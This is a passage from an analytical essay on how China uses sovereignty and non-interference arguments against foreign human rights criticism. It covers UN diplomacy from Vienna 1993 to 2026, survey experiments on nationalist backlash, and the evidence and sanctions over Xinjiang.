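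The government's argument about subsistence has three steps. First, starving people cannot use any other right, so subsistence is the most important one. Second, China had "basically solved" the problem of food and clothing by 1991, but it was still poor, and social turmoil could undo the gains. Third, keeping order therefore protects the right to subsistence. The third step matters most to the state's critics because it presents the suppression of protest as a defence of human rights. The government published this argument two years after the killings in Beijing.

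Finally, Chinese officials question their accusers' standing to criticize them. According to Xinhua, China's UN mission replied to the American-led statement of December 2026 by bringing up the transatlantic slave trade, wartime aggression, police brutality and hostility to migrants. Since 1998 Beijing has regularly published its own report on human rights in the United States, in response to the State Department's yearly reports on other countries.

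The white paper does allow some exceptions. It accepts that the international community should "interfere with and stop" acts that endanger peace and security, such as colonialism, foreign occupation, apartheid, racial discrimination and genocide.

### Bangkok and Vienna

Other governments soon made similar arguments. In spring 1993, governments from Asia and the Pacific met in Bangkok to prepare for a UN world conference on human rights in Vienna that June. The Independent reported that 49 governments attended and that Thailand's prime minister, Chuan Leekpai, told them that changes in human rights practice "must emerge primarily from within". Chuan led an elected government, so the idea did not appeal only to dictators. The meeting's *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually called the Bangkok Declaration, contains most of Beijing's themes. It also opposes making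 development aid conditional on human rights, as Chinese diplomats had done at the UN since 1972.

In Vienna, China sent a delegation of 27. *China auf der Menschenrechtskonferenz* (1993), a German report from the time, describes its strategy as attack being the best defence. China told the conference that individuals must put the state's rights before their own, while the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, insisted that basic rights are universal, according to Deseret News' *U.N. Official Seeks More Protection for Refugees*. The conference's final text, the *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), combines parts of both positions:

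| Issue | Bangkok, April 1993 | Vienna, June 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside criticism | Non-interference; no use of rights for political pressure | Protecting rights is a "legitimate concern of the international community" |
| Cultural differences | States must bear them in mind | States must bear them in mind, but every state must protect all rights whatever its system |
| Development | A universal right; the main obstacles lie in the world economy | A universal right, but lack of development cannot justify curtailing other rights |
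| Separatism | Self-determination must not undermine a state's territory | The same protection, for states whose government represents the whole people without distinction |

Zhang and Buzan point out that the Vienna text includes principles from Bangkok, and they cite earlier scholars who called China "a big winner" at Vienna. China gained recognition for the right to development and a reference to national differences. But the text attaches a condition to each that Beijing's critics can use, and it describes the universality of human rights as "beyond question".

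### From defence to rival resolutions

For more than twenty years China used these ideas mainly to defeat other governments' drafts, but in 2017 it began submitting its own to the Human Rights Council. Chinese officials described the change openly. *The Emerging Chinese Model of Statist Human Rights* (Mitchell, 2022) reports that at a 2018 symposium in Beijing, Qiangba Puncog, a vice-chairman of China's legislature, called for China to stop passively accepting Western norms and start promoting "Chinese proposals". In a message to the symposium, President Xi Jinping called a happy life "the greatest human right".

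| Date | Subject of China's resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Development's contribution to human rights | 30 | 13 | 3 |
| March 2018 | "Mutually beneficial cooperation" | 28 | 1 | 17 |
| July 2025 | Development's contribution, new version | No vote | | |
| October 2025 | Economic and social rights and inequality | No vote | | |
| October 2026 | Accessibility | No vote | | |

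The first resolution, *The contribution of development to the enjoyment of all human rights* (2017), is little more than a page long, and most of its sentences are hard to object to. Its meaning is clearest when compared with the Vienna text, from which it borrows. In Vienna, governments agreed that democracy, development and human rights reinforce one another, but China's version drops democracy. Governments also agreed that development helps people enjoy their rights, but that a lack of it does not justify restricting them. China kept only the first half of that sentence. It also added "community of shared future", one of Xi's foreign policy slogans.

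The United States demanded a vote and objected that China was trying to "reframe" the relationship between development and rights, according to the Central Tibetan Administration. European members, Japan and the United States voted no. Many elected governments voted yes, including Brazil, Ghana, India, Indonesia and South Africa. They could fairly have said that the text never ranks development above other rights and reaffirms that all rights deserve the same emphasis.

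*Promoting mutually beneficial cooperation in the field of human rights* (2018) goes further. The resolution is mostly about what governments can do for one another, whereas human rights law mainly concerns what a government owes the people under its power. Under it, governments should offer technical help, but only at the request of the state concerned and in line with its priorities, and should treat the Council's periodic review of each country as a "constructive dialogue". The resolution contains nothing about victims, investigations or what should happen when a government refuses to cooperate. It does repeat the Vienna principle that every state must protect all rights whatever its system, which may have made it harder to oppose. Of the nine governments still on the Council that had voted no in 2017, eight abstained and the United States cast the only vote against.

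Opposition had grown by the time China brought back a version of the cooperation text in June 2020. The text passed by only 23 votes to 16, with 8 abstentions.

In 2025 the development resolution passed by consensus, without the vote that the United States had forced in 2017. More than 40 governments co-sponsored it, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. The United States no longer took part in the Council, and China had accepted different wording. The UN Human Rights Council's 2025 text includes a statement, absent in 2017, that development must be consistent with states' obligations under human rights law, which China's critics can now quote against it. The text also calls for people's "active, free and meaningful participation" in development. Iceland still put on record its view that human rights should guide all development work, according to its foreign ministry's *HRC59*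 (2025).

Beijing has since moved to subjects that almost nobody opposes. Nearly 70 countries supported its October 2025 resolution on inequality, according to Raja, who covered the session for the Third World Network, a research group based in Malaysia. A year later, China proposed a resolution on accessibility for older and disabled people on behalf of 47 countries. Xinhua's *Le Conseil des droits de l'homme adopte une résolution* (2026) notes that it also covers artificial intelligence. The accessibility resolution does no harm to human rights, but each success makes China look like a sponsor of human rights rather than a country accused of violating them, and gives other governments practice in working with it.

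Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Chen argues that China once wanted only to escape scrutiny but is now gradually weakening the principle that governments must answer for violations. Zhang and Buzan are more sympathetic and see China as one participant in a worldwide debate about morality in which non-Western countries have an equal right to speak. They are right that the West has no monopoly on the subject. A Chinese diplomat, P. C. Chang, helped draft the Universal Declaration in the 1940s, and newly independent states later helped vote the main human rights treaties into force. But this history undermines Beijing's suggestion that outsiders imposed these norms. The people with most at stake, such as Uyghur detainees, also have no say in resolutions that governments negotiate among themselves.

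### Does the law support non-interference?

Article 2(7) protects less than the white paper suggests. It bars the UN from "intervening", and governments have argued since 1945 about whether a debate or a critical report counts as intervening. South Africa cited the article to object when the UN discussed apartheid, and China supported the UN. Elsewhere in the Charter, members promise to act together and separately for universal respect for human rights. The General Assembly declarations the white paper cites are not binding.

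The treaties China has joined are a stronger reply. It ratified the convention on discrimination against women in 1980, joined the one on racial discrimination in 1981, and ratified the convention against torture in 1988 and the covenant on economic and social rights in 2001. A state that joins such a treaty uses its sovereignty to make promises to other states, and each treaty has a committee of experts that reviews how its members keep them. Torture in a Chinese police station is therefore no longer a purely domestic matter.

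Beijing says it keeps its promises in its own way. It reports to the committees and takes their questions, but it holds that only the state itself can put a treaty into practice, through domestic law. When it ratified the torture convention, it opted out, as the treaty allows, of inquiries that the committee opens on its own initiative. It also distinguishes expert review from resolutions by rival governments, which it regards as political. The distinction has some merit, since governments are selective about their targets, as the West's silence about China before 1989 showed. But Beijing also rejected the Xinjiang assessment, which came from UN staff rather than rival governments.

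The white paper's exceptions for racial discrimination and genocide also weaken Beijing's argument, since they would allow the world to act on credible claims that China persecutes Uyghurs or Tibetans because of who they are. Chinese officials could reply that events inside Xinjiang do not threaten international peace, but the same was arguably true of much of apartheid. In practice they dispute the facts. The white paper states that China has no political prisoners, and the mission's statement of December 2026 describes progress in Xinjiang as "there for all to see". Only an independent investigation could settle such a dispute, and Beijing opposes one as interference.

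China can point to the Vienna Declaration's clause about national differences and to the right to development. But it joined the consensus on the whole text, including the duty of every state to protect all rights and the rule that poverty is no excuse for violating them. Even in a poor country, it is hard to see how torturing prisoners or jailing writers would help feed people. The poverty argument has also weakened since 1991, when hundreds of millions of Chinese were very poor. In *The Communist Party of China and Human Rights Protection* (2021), the government still called subsistence and development the primary rights, although it had already declared extreme poverty eliminated.

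The charge of double standards often has a basis in fact. It gives listeners reason to doubt the accusers' motives, but it has no bearing on whether the accusations are true. The fear of intervention also has a basis, since states have used human rights to justify coercion abroad, as Zhang and Buzan note. That history is a good reason to restrict the use of force, but a much weaker reason to prevent a debate in Geneva.

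### Does China follow its own rule?

China has often criticized how other countries treat people. In 1963 Mao publicly urged people of all colours to support Black Americans against racial discrimination. More recently, China voted for a Council resolution on Palestinian self-determination (Human Rights Voices, 2025), and in March 2026 it joined Iran and Cuba in requesting an urgent debate on an air attack on a girls' school (UN Geneva, 2026). These last two cases are poor evidence of hypocrisy, because Beijing has always made an exception to its sovereignty argument for foreign occupation and aggression. Mao's appeal and China's reports on the United States are better evidence, because they concern how a government treats its own citizens. Chinese officials can defend the reports as a response to Washington's own, which they would stop publishing if Washington did the same.

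Beijing's treatment of exiles is much harder to reconcile with its rule against interference. In June 1993 Austria invited the Dalai Lama to Vienna for the opening of the world conference. China intervened against his presence and had its objections circulated in the Chinese delegation's *Letter dated 24 June 1993*. Austria would seem entitled to decide whom it invites to its own capital, but Chinese officials regard the Dalai Lama as a separatist and therefore consider receiving him interference in China. If merely hosting a critic is interference, then China's demand that another government turn him away is interference too.

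Since then, the pressure has reached less famous people. Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 covers acts committed abroad, even by people who have never lived in the city. The authorities have applied it to exiles through the bounties on Carmen Lau and Anna Kwok. In December 2024, Chen Jinping pleaded guilty in New York to acting as an illegal Chinese agent by helping to run an undeclared police station in Manhattan. Beijing has described such offices as service centres where volunteers help Chinese citizens abroad with paperwork such as driving licences.

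The ethnic unity law of 2026 also has provisions that apply outside China. Newsroom America reported that the thirteen governments that criticised the law in December used Beijing's own principle against it, warning that these provisions could infringe "the sovereignty of other states". Many countries prosecute some crimes committed abroad, the United States more than most, and China can cite this in its defence. But those laws normally deal with acts such as terrorism or bribery, while the Hong Kong cases largely concern speeches and lobbying that are legal where the exiles live. When Hong Kong police question an activist's parents, they are also trying to control what the activist says abroad.

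The UN has been slow to address transnational repression. In July 2025 the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution that condemned reprisals and surveillance abroad but left out the term "transnational repression". The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) regretted the omission in its *Key outcomes of the 59th Human Rights Council session*.

### Who finds the argument persuasive?

For governments that won independence from European empires, sovereignty is a recent and hard-won protection. China has appealed to that experience since the 1950s, when it promoted the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include non-interference. Mitchell describes them as a reading of the UN Charter meant to guarantee the survival of decolonised states. Leaders who remember foreign rule, or whose voters do, may distrust a European lecture on human rights even when they dislike China's actions.

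States with separatist movements have a more specific interest in the Bangkok Declaration, which limits self-determination to peoples under colonial rule or foreign occupation and so excludes most minorities inside an independent state. It also condemns terrorism as a threat to states' territorial integrity. In 1993 this wording suited India in Kashmir and Indonesia in Aceh as well as China in Tibet. The Vienna text also protects territorial integrity, but on the condition that a state's government represents the whole people, and an excluded minority can argue that its government does not.

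These interests probably explain support for general principles better than they explain votes on China, since Hendrix and Noland found that separatist conflicts hardly mattered in the Xinjiang vote. A government may agree with the principle and still abstain, or vote with China for other reasons and cite the principle afterwards.

Many Asians outside government rejected the argument from the start. Days before the official Bangkok meeting, activists from across the region held their own conference there. Their declaration said that human rights are universal and rooted in many cultures, and it rejected cultural practices that violate them, as Ina records in *国連世界人権会議における「西欧型」人権批判論* (1996). Samuel's *Contestation in Vienna*, an account from a Sri Lankan magazine, says the governments' text fell far short of what Asian activists wanted and was an attempt to pre-empt criticism.

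A history of foreign domination does not always make a government sympathetic to Beijing. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost their independence to the Soviet Union for half a century, and they remember outside criticism of Moscow as help. All three signed the statement against China in December 2026.

Most governments also do not apply non-interference as a general rule. In July 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted by consensus a resolution on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. China was a member and did not request a vote. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation regularly sponsors that resolution, although most of its members on the Council had opposed even a debate on Xinjiang.

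## What happens to foreign criticism inside China?

Beijing argues against foreign interference to its own citizens as well as to other governments. Citizens' reactions matter because the boomerang strategy depends on local activists winning wider support at home. It can work in China only if independent groups survive there and foreign criticism makes ordinary people less satisfied with their government.

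### What is left of independent groups

Early on 9 July 2015, police detained Wang Yu, a lawyer at the Fengrui law firm. By the end of the month more than two hundred lawyers and activists were under investigation, according to *Hostile Forces* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2022), a political scientist's book on how the Communist Party handles foreign criticism at home. The Ministry of Public Security announced that police had smashed a "major criminal gang". Many of those investigated were "rights-defence" lawyers, who represented people harmed by government policies in cases from food safety to minority rights. By trying to hold officials to China's own laws, they provided some of the little domestic pressure that the spiral model requires. Lawyers who visit detainees and read case files can also supply the names and dates that foreign campaigners need.

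In January 2017 a law on foreign NGOs made it harder for outsiders to support Chinese groups. A foreign organisation that wants an office in China must find an approved Chinese body to sponsor it and then register with the police, who can inspect its premises and question its staff. Chinese groups may not take money from a foreign organisation that has neither registered nor filed a temporary project. Gruffydd-Jones links the law to the Arab uprisings of 2011, after which many authoritarian governments came to see foreign NGOs as a threat to their rule.

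The authorities have also acted against groups that Chinese citizens founded and ran. The Zhongze centre in Beijing, a well-known legal aid organisation for women, closed in early 2016 under pressure from the city's police. Xu Zhiyong, who helped found a movement for the rule of law and against corruption, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2014 and fourteen years in 2023.

People in China still protest about pollution, factory closures and the demolition of homes, but usually only against local officials. Protests about sensitive human rights issues are much rarer, because they would have to unite people from different regions and classes. Public anger can still spread quickly online, and it sometimes changes policy. But so few lawyers and organisations are left that hardly anyone can keep pressing a demand after the anger fades.

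### Which criticism the party lets people see

Chinese censors let some foreign criticism through, though many people assume they keep it all out. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 cases from 1979 to 2011 in which foreigners publicly pressed China over human rights, including critical statements, sanctions and meetings with dissidents. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, reported 228 of them, or about 17 percent, even though the party's Propaganda Department controls it closely. After Tiananmen, the paper reported about nine cases a year.

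The paper covered some kinds of criticism much more than others. The table combines the book's results with those of *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018), an earlier article that used the same data:

| Kind of foreign criticism | Coverage in the People's Daily |
|---|---|
| From the United States | More than twice as likely as from other Western sources |
| From non-Western countries | Less than a tenth as likely as from the United States |
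| About Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and similar regions | Almost twice as likely as other subjects |
| General remarks about human rights | More than twice as likely as specific abuses |
| About well-known policies, such as the one-child policy | Almost four times as likely as specific abuses |
| Also reported in the New York Times | Almost twice as likely as less prominent criticism |
| American, within 28 days of a clash with the United States | More than five times the usual amount |
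| American, within 28 days of a visit there by Chinese leaders | Little more than a third of the usual amount |

According to the article, specific abuses appeared in 0.4 percent of cases, but the book's ratios imply a much higher share. In both sources, the newspaper preferred vague criticism to detailed accusations.

Chinese state media omitted or played down some very prominent criticism. After deadly ethnic violence in Xinjiang's capital, Ürümqi, in July 2009, Turkish ministers accused China of genocide. State media barely mentioned the Turkish reaction and attacked French and American news coverage instead. In 2020 African ambassadors protested against the treatment of Africans in Guangzhou during the pandemic, including evictions by landlords. The People's Daily referred only to "incidents" and a meeting. When the US State Department criticised the same events, the paper called its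 remarks arrogant and provocative.

The People's Daily also reported nearly all the UN draft resolutions on China, presenting them as American attacks that Chinese diplomats had defeated. The exception was the Sub-Commission's resolution on Tibet in August 1991, which passed. The paper reported only that a UN conference on Tibet was under way. China's no-action motions therefore helped the party at home as well as in Geneva, because each one gave the party a victory to report.

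The effect of New York Times coverage suggests that editors choose which criticism to print partly because readers find it exciting or have already heard it elsewhere. But the People's Daily also publicised criticism that few Chinese people would otherwise have known about. It ignored Human Rights Watch's annual reports on China for years, then covered them heavily after the Arab uprisings, although the New York Times was not reporting them. In January 2012 it reported that the organisation had criticised forced relocation in Tibet, forced confessions and torture. Editors therefore did not always keep out specific accusations, and they had no need to print these if they only wanted to protect the newspaper's credibility.

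The data come from English-language sources, which probably miss much criticism from outside the West, and they end before Xi Jinping took power in 2012. They also cannot show what officials intended. But the pattern is hard to explain if the party regards all criticism as harmful.

### The reaction to Tibet in 2008

In late 2007 the US Congress awarded the Dalai Lama its Congressional Gold Medal. Chinese media kept quiet, but monks in Tibet heard the news from foreign radio and websites, celebrated it, and were jailed. A few months later, demands for their release helped start the largest unrest in Tibet for years. On 14 March 2008 protests in Lhasa, the regional capital, turned into riots in which Tibetans killed Han Chinese civilians and burned businesses. The authorities sent in thousands of armed police and troops, and Human Rights Watch accused them of arbitrary mass arrests and torture.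 The medal had encouraged activists, as the boomerang model predicts, but it did not protect them from the crackdown.

At first the party tried to suppress the news. It blocked foreign news sites and expelled journalists from Tibet, and in the first few days Xinhua, the state news agency, published only a five-line note. But people shared the story in online forums. On 22 March the state media started reporting foreign criticism prominently, which let them talk about the West instead of the crackdown.

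Chinese state media treated mistakes and insults by Western journalists as proof that reports of repression were also false. The BBC illustrated a story about Chinese repression with a photograph of police beating Tibetans in Nepal. Jack Cafferty, a CNN commentator, called China's leaders "goons and thugs", and Xinhua ran ten headlines about the remark in two months. The Chinese government had made reporting mistakes more likely by keeping reporters out of Tibet.

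The Olympic torch relay then gave the public something to defend. In Paris in April, protesters tried to grab the torch from Jin Jing, a Chinese Paralympic fencer, who became a national heroine. More than five million people signed a government-sponsored online petition against separatism and in defence of the torch. A student, Rao Jin, set up the website anti-CNN.com to expose Western bias. By 18 April crowds were protesting outside branches of Carrefour, a French supermarket chain. Chinese consumers boycotted the clothing company H&M in 2021 in a similar dispute over Xinjiang.

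These protests do not show what most Chinese people thought, because officials encouraged the protests while censors removed other views. But Chinese students also marched in cities such as London and Sydney, where they could read foreign news freely, and some burned Tibetan flags. Their anger suggests that the party used a feeling that already existed.

The party changed its approach afterwards. In June 2008 Hu Jintao, then China's leader, said state media should set the agenda instead of reacting to events. Before 2008 state media rarely mentioned foreign leaders' meetings with the Dalai Lama, but afterwards they covered nearly all of them. They also began to break the news of dissidents' arrests by reporting American complaints about them. Two days after the Fengrui arrests became public, Xinhua described the State Department's criticism as an attack by "Western forces". This coverage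 was still risky because it spread news of the arrests. One user of Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, said people would not have known about the arrests without the Americans' comments.

### Why criticism can backfire

Gruffydd-Jones explains these reactions with social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. The nation is probably the most important of these groups in China, and 93 percent of respondents in a 2018 survey said they were proud of it. When an outsider criticises the group, its members may feel personally attacked. They look for counterarguments and may end up thinking better of their country's record than before.

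This happens when foreign criticism is what Gruffydd-Jones calls hostile pressure, meaning that citizens see it as an attack by a rival and not as concern for victims. Criticism is more likely to look hostile if it comes from a rival power, especially during a dispute, or concerns territory that citizens fear losing. Vague criticism also looks more hostile than a detailed account of what happened to particular people. The People's Daily tended to report criticism with these features. In this theory, the party benefits both from hostile pressure, which makes citizens defend their country, and from censorship, which keeps most other criticism from them.

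The theory predicts that people who are already patriotic react most strongly to foreign criticism. Unlike the familiar idea that people rally round the flag in a crisis, it does not predict that criticism makes people more patriotic. It also applies only if citizens identify the government with the nation. The party encouraged this after Tiananmen through a "patriotic education" campaign in schools and the media.

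The earlier campaign against footbinding shows what can happen without that link. In the late nineteenth century, Western missionaries campaigned to stop families from tightly wrapping girls' feet to keep them small. Many Chinese people hated foreigners at the time, but they also despised the ruling Qing dynasty, which made little effort to portray the campaign as an attack on China. Chinese reformers took up the cause because they thought ending footbinding would strengthen the nation, and the practice largely died out within about fifty years.

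### Two experiments on women's rights

In early 2016 Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users. They matched the population in age and sex but were richer, better educated and more urban. Questions about torture or Tibet could have endangered respondents, so the survey covered women's rights, which the party claims to champion.

The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group read nothing first. The other two first read that a foreign spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China and called on the government to improve them. She spoke for the United States in one version and in the other for the African Union, an association of African states that is friendly with China.

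People who read the American criticism were 6.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to say that women's rights in China were not good enough, and 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. For comparison, women were about 12 points more likely than men to be dissatisfied. The African Union's criticism had no measurable effect.

At the end of the survey, the people who had read criticism saw another sentence, in which the spokeswoman blamed government leaders rather than the Chinese people. When they answered again, the effect of the American criticism had disappeared. Among those who had also seen a small Chinese flag on the screen, the effect reversed, and they were 5.7 points more likely than the control group to be dissatisfied. This evidence is weaker than the first comparison, because people had already answered similar questions and may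 have guessed what the researcher wanted to know.

A second experiment, in early 2018, used stories written in Xinhua's style and a new sample of 1,211 people. One story described an invented women's rights foundation. Another reported that the authorities had closed it, and a third added American criticism of the closure. Respondents could then "like" a post from activists who wanted a women's centre to reopen, and choose which of four organisations should receive $150.

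News of the closure alone made people slightly more critical. Of those who read it, 47.7 percent said women's rights were not good enough, compared with 40.4 percent of those who had read only about the foundation. Two thirds liked the activists' post. When the story included American criticism, the share who liked the post fell by 9.5 percentage points. The share who chose the women's group for the donation fell by 12.4 points, and more people chose a group that defended China's claims in the South China Sea. Support for the post and the women's group fell further if the foundation had "Tibet" in its name. If the Americans blamed only top leaders and said the Chinese people respected women's rights, the backfire again disappeared.

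Some respondents also read a reply from the Chinese government. Support for the activists' post fell by 8.2 points when the government accused the United States of using human rights to threaten China's stability, and rose when it told the United States not to interfere in China's affairs. This is only one result, but it suggests that the non-interference argument Beijing uses at the UN may persuade its own citizens less than portraying the United States as a hostile rival does.

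In both experiments, the reaction was strongest among patriotic people and those who distrusted American policy towards China. People who thought well of the United States reacted more strongly, so general dislike of the country does not explain the reaction. Those who reacted most were also liberal, urban and well educated, and they included as many women as men. Activists would normally look for supporters among such people.

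The African Union differs from the United States in many ways besides its relations with China, so the contrast does not prove that perceived hostility caused the result. Interviews offer some support for that explanation. In spring 2016, Gruffydd-Jones and research assistants spoke to 170 people in a city in eastern China. Many thought both critics of China's record on women's rights were hypocritical. Many also said the United States was using the issue to attack China, but only one person thought this of the African Union.

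The interviews also showed that patriotism has limits, since most people accepted criticism of air pollution even from the United States. In 2012 the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, attacked the American embassy for publishing hourly readings of Beijing's air quality, but most online comments on the article agreed with the embassy. People could see the smog for themselves, unlike conditions inside a prison or a camp in Xinjiang.

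### Obama meets the Dalai Lama

The women's rights experiments tested reactions to a few sentences on a screen, but Gruffydd-Jones was able to study reactions to a real event. In July 2011 the Asian Barometer, a survey organisation, happened to be interviewing people across China about politics when the White House announced that President Obama would meet the Dalai Lama the next day. The meeting took place late on 16 July, Chinese time, and the next morning Chinese newspapers prominently attacked it as an attempt to split the country.

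The interviewers asked people to rate how democratic China was, from 1 to 10. Gruffydd-Jones compared 1,539 people interviewed in the five days before and the five days after the news. The average rating rose from 6.64 to 7.2. Among people with high national pride, the share who placed China in the democratic half of the scale rose by 11.4 points. People interviewed after the news were also more positive about free speech, corruption and the economy, although the meeting had nothing to do with corruption or the economy.

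Many Chinese people understand democracy as government that takes account of what the majority wants, not necessarily as competitive elections. But the ratings also rose among those who saw choosing leaders as the essential feature of democracy.

The interviewers did not choose at random whom to visit before and after the meeting, so the two groups could have differed even without it. The analysis adjusts for differences such as age, education and province. The two groups also gave almost identical ratings to Japan and India, which suggests they were similar. A deadly attack in Xinjiang on 18 July could also have caused the change, but newspapers did not report it until the 19th, and the timing fits the meeting better.

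The effect of the meeting is harder to separate from the effect of the party's coverage, because newspapers printed glowing reports on Tibet's development beside the attacks on Obama. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the criticism and the propaganda, though Chinese readers usually receive the two together anyway. The survey did not include residents of Tibet and Xinjiang, so it cannot show how the people the meeting was meant to help reacted.

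### Do these reactions matter?

People who live under censorship may not tell an interviewer what they think. Gruffydd-Jones replies that foreign criticism did not seem to make respondents more afraid. They did not refuse to answer more often, and after Obama's meeting they were no less willing to admit joining protests or other collective action. Since all the groups lived under the same censorship, fear alone cannot easily explain the differences between them. The absolute figures are less trustworthy, because an average of 7.2 for democracy may reflect caution as much as belief.

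Some people may also have exaggerated their loyalty because they were annoyed. Gruffydd-Jones argues that this would still matter, since activists lose support whether people reject them out of conviction or to look patriotic. This argument is convincing for public acts such as liking a post, but less so as evidence that criticism changes what people believe about their rights.

The effects may also be brief. After the Dalai Lama's visit, ratings of Chinese democracy returned to normal within four or five days, and nobody followed up with the participants in the women's rights experiments. When Gruffydd-Jones compared the twenty days before and after the meeting, the difference was about half as large. That longer period also includes the high-speed train crash near Wenzhou on 23 July, which made many people furious with the government and may explain part of the decline.

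Repeated criticism could have a lasting effect even if no single case does. Gruffydd-Jones points to a 2001 survey in which Chinese people were among the most positive in the world about human rights in their own country, after a decade of intense foreign criticism. But in the same comparison, Turkey received nearly as much attention in the international press and its people were among the most negative, so the survey is weak evidence of a lasting effect. Even a few days of support may be useful to the party if they come just after a crackdown, when protest is most likely.

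It is also unclear how much public opinion influences a government without competitive elections. Gruffydd-Jones gives several examples where it did. Anger over wrongful executions helped change the use of the death penalty. A long campaign and an online outcry preceded the 2015 law against domestic violence. In 2018 Weibo dropped a ban on gay content after users protested and the People's Daily called for respect for sexual orientation.

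None of these changes threatened the party's control. Public sympathy would probably have done less for the rights lawyers or for Tibetans, whom the party sees as political threats. Public anger also does not always favour human rights. In 2011 a court replaced a murderer's life sentence with death after an online campaign demanded it. If most citizens support a crackdown, the party has even less reason to stop it.

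### Criticism that might not backfire

These results suggest that foreigners should criticise named leaders over specific abuses, and that neutral countries or organisations should speak first. Gruffydd-Jones gives much the same advice. But this is also the criticism that Chinese censors are most likely to block. In May 2020 Chris Patten, the last British governor of Hong Kong, criticised a planned security law for the city, and state newspapers covered his remarks widely. When he called Xi Jinping a dictator a few days later, the papers ignored the remark.

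Criticism can have the opposite effect where the government does not control the news. In a later experiment in April 2020, Gruffydd-Jones asked 418 people in Britain to rate their government's response to Covid-19. Those who read that foreign politicians had criticised the response rated it 48.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 57.3 among those who did not read this. Press freedom may not be the only reason, because Britain differs from China in many other ways, such as having faced fewer foreign attacks on its human rights record.

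Campaigners also face a conflict between pressing leaders and persuading the public. The United States has the most power to punish Chinese leaders for repression, but its criticism is also the easiest to present as an attack. Gruffydd-Jones does not conclude that foreigners should keep quiet. Many activists in mainland China and Hong Kong welcomed foreign support, and some accepted that it would put off part of the public. Foreign attention has also helped some prisoners, probably including five feminists whom the police released on bail in 2015.

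Chinese media barely mentioned the UN's 2022 report on Xinjiang, according to *Why non-western voices are key to addressing human rights violations in China*, a University of Kent comment by Gruffydd-Jones on the Human Rights Council's vote that October. Gruffydd-Jones argues that a UN debate would have posed a greater risk to the party at home if non-Western governments had joined in the criticism.

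## What did the Xinjiang campaign change?

The Xinjiang campaign had stronger evidence and heavier economic measures than any earlier human rights campaign against China. Exiles and researchers exposed the mass detentions while they were still happening, Western governments imposed sanctions together, and the United States closed its market to goods from the whole region. If outside pressure can change how the Chinese state treats a minority, it should have had some effect in Xinjiang.

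### How outsiders learned about the camps

Beijing presents its policy in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism, and Uyghur attackers had killed civilians, including at Kunming railway station in 2014. But from the spring of 2017, police sent people to camps without trial, often for ordinary religious practice or having relatives abroad. Detainees had to study Mandarin and party doctrine, and many who later left the country described beatings and torture. Outside the camps, the authorities monitored Uyghurs' phones, lodged officials in their homes, demolished mosques and forced many women to accept sterilisation or contraceptive devices. According to official statistics, the region's birth rate roughly halved between 2017 and 2019.

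Foreign reporters could not work freely in Xinjiang, so much of the early evidence came from government records. Local officials had published tenders for building the camps, and some tenders specified watchtowers and barbed wire. Adrian Zenz, a German anthropologist, and other researchers collected these records in 2018 and compared them with satellite images, which showed walled compounds under construction. People who had been inside could also describe the camps. Sayragul Sauytbay, an ethnic Kazakh, testified in a court in Kazakhstan in July 2018 that she had taught for four months in a camp with 2,500 inmates. She called it "a prison in the mountains", according to ChinaFile's *‘Reeducating’ Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2019).

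Leaked documents then made the official explanation much harder to believe. In November 2019 news organisations published an internal manual with instructions for camp staff to prevent escapes and double-lock dormitory doors. In May 2022 Zenz and a group of news outlets released the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker had taken from police computers in two counties. The files include photographs of more than 2,800 detainees aged 15 to 73.

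Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people the camps held. ChinaFile's *Where Did the One Million Figure for Detentions in Xinjiang's Camps Come From?* (2019) reported that researchers using different methods all arrived at about one million. One group interviewed eight Uyghurs about how many people in their villages had been detained, then applied those proportions to the wider population. Another estimate used a leaked table of uncertain origin that listed 892,000 detainees in 68 counties.

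Neither basis was solid, but later evidence supported the result. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) analysed an internal speech from June 2018 by Zhao Kezhi, then minister of public security. The speech makes estimates of one to two million detainees more plausible. It also indicates that Xi Jinping knew about the campaign, supported it and backed more spending on detention facilities and staff.

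### Sanctions and counter-sanctions

On 22 March 2021 the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States announced sanctions on Xinjiang officials. The EU listed four officials and a police body, its first human rights sanctions on China since the arms embargo of 1989. The travel bans and asset freezes did China little harm. The Europeans left out Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's party secretary, whom the United States had sanctioned the year before. Seven months later the party promoted one of the four officials, Wang Junzheng, to run Tibet.

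China retaliated within hours by sanctioning ten Europeans and four institutions, including five members of the European Parliament, Zenz, the Berlin research institute MERICS and the committee of EU ambassadors that handles foreign policy. Later that week it added British politicians, a British scholar of the Uyghurs and an unofficial tribunal in London. Specialists on China may need to travel there, unlike most politicians, so the sanctions gave younger scholars a reason to choose a safer subject.

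The retaliation also stalled a deal that Beijing wanted. In December 2020, after seven years of talks, the EU and China had concluded an agreement to give their companies better access to each other's markets. In May 2021 the European Parliament voted by 599 to 30, with 58 abstentions, not to consider ratifying it while China's sanctions lasted. Its members were defending their own colleagues as well as the Uyghurs, and the deal might have survived if China had retaliated more mildly.

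China lifted its sanctions on serving members of the European Parliament and on the Parliament's human rights subcommittee in April 2025. President Trump had just raised tariffs sharply, and Beijing wanted better relations with Europe. It did not do the same for Zenz or MERICS, and the investment agreement did not return to a vote that year. Because China had imposed the sanctions itself, it could later lift them as a concession without changing anything in Xinjiang.

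Companies were easier to punish than governments. Two days after the March sanctions, the party's Communist Youth League drew attention to an old statement in which the Swedish clothing company H&M expressed concern about forced labour and said it did not source products from Xinjiang. Chinese shopping sites removed H&M's goods, map apps stopped showing its shops, and celebrities cancelled their contracts with it. Landlords closed some of its shops, and its sales in China fell by about a quarter that spring.

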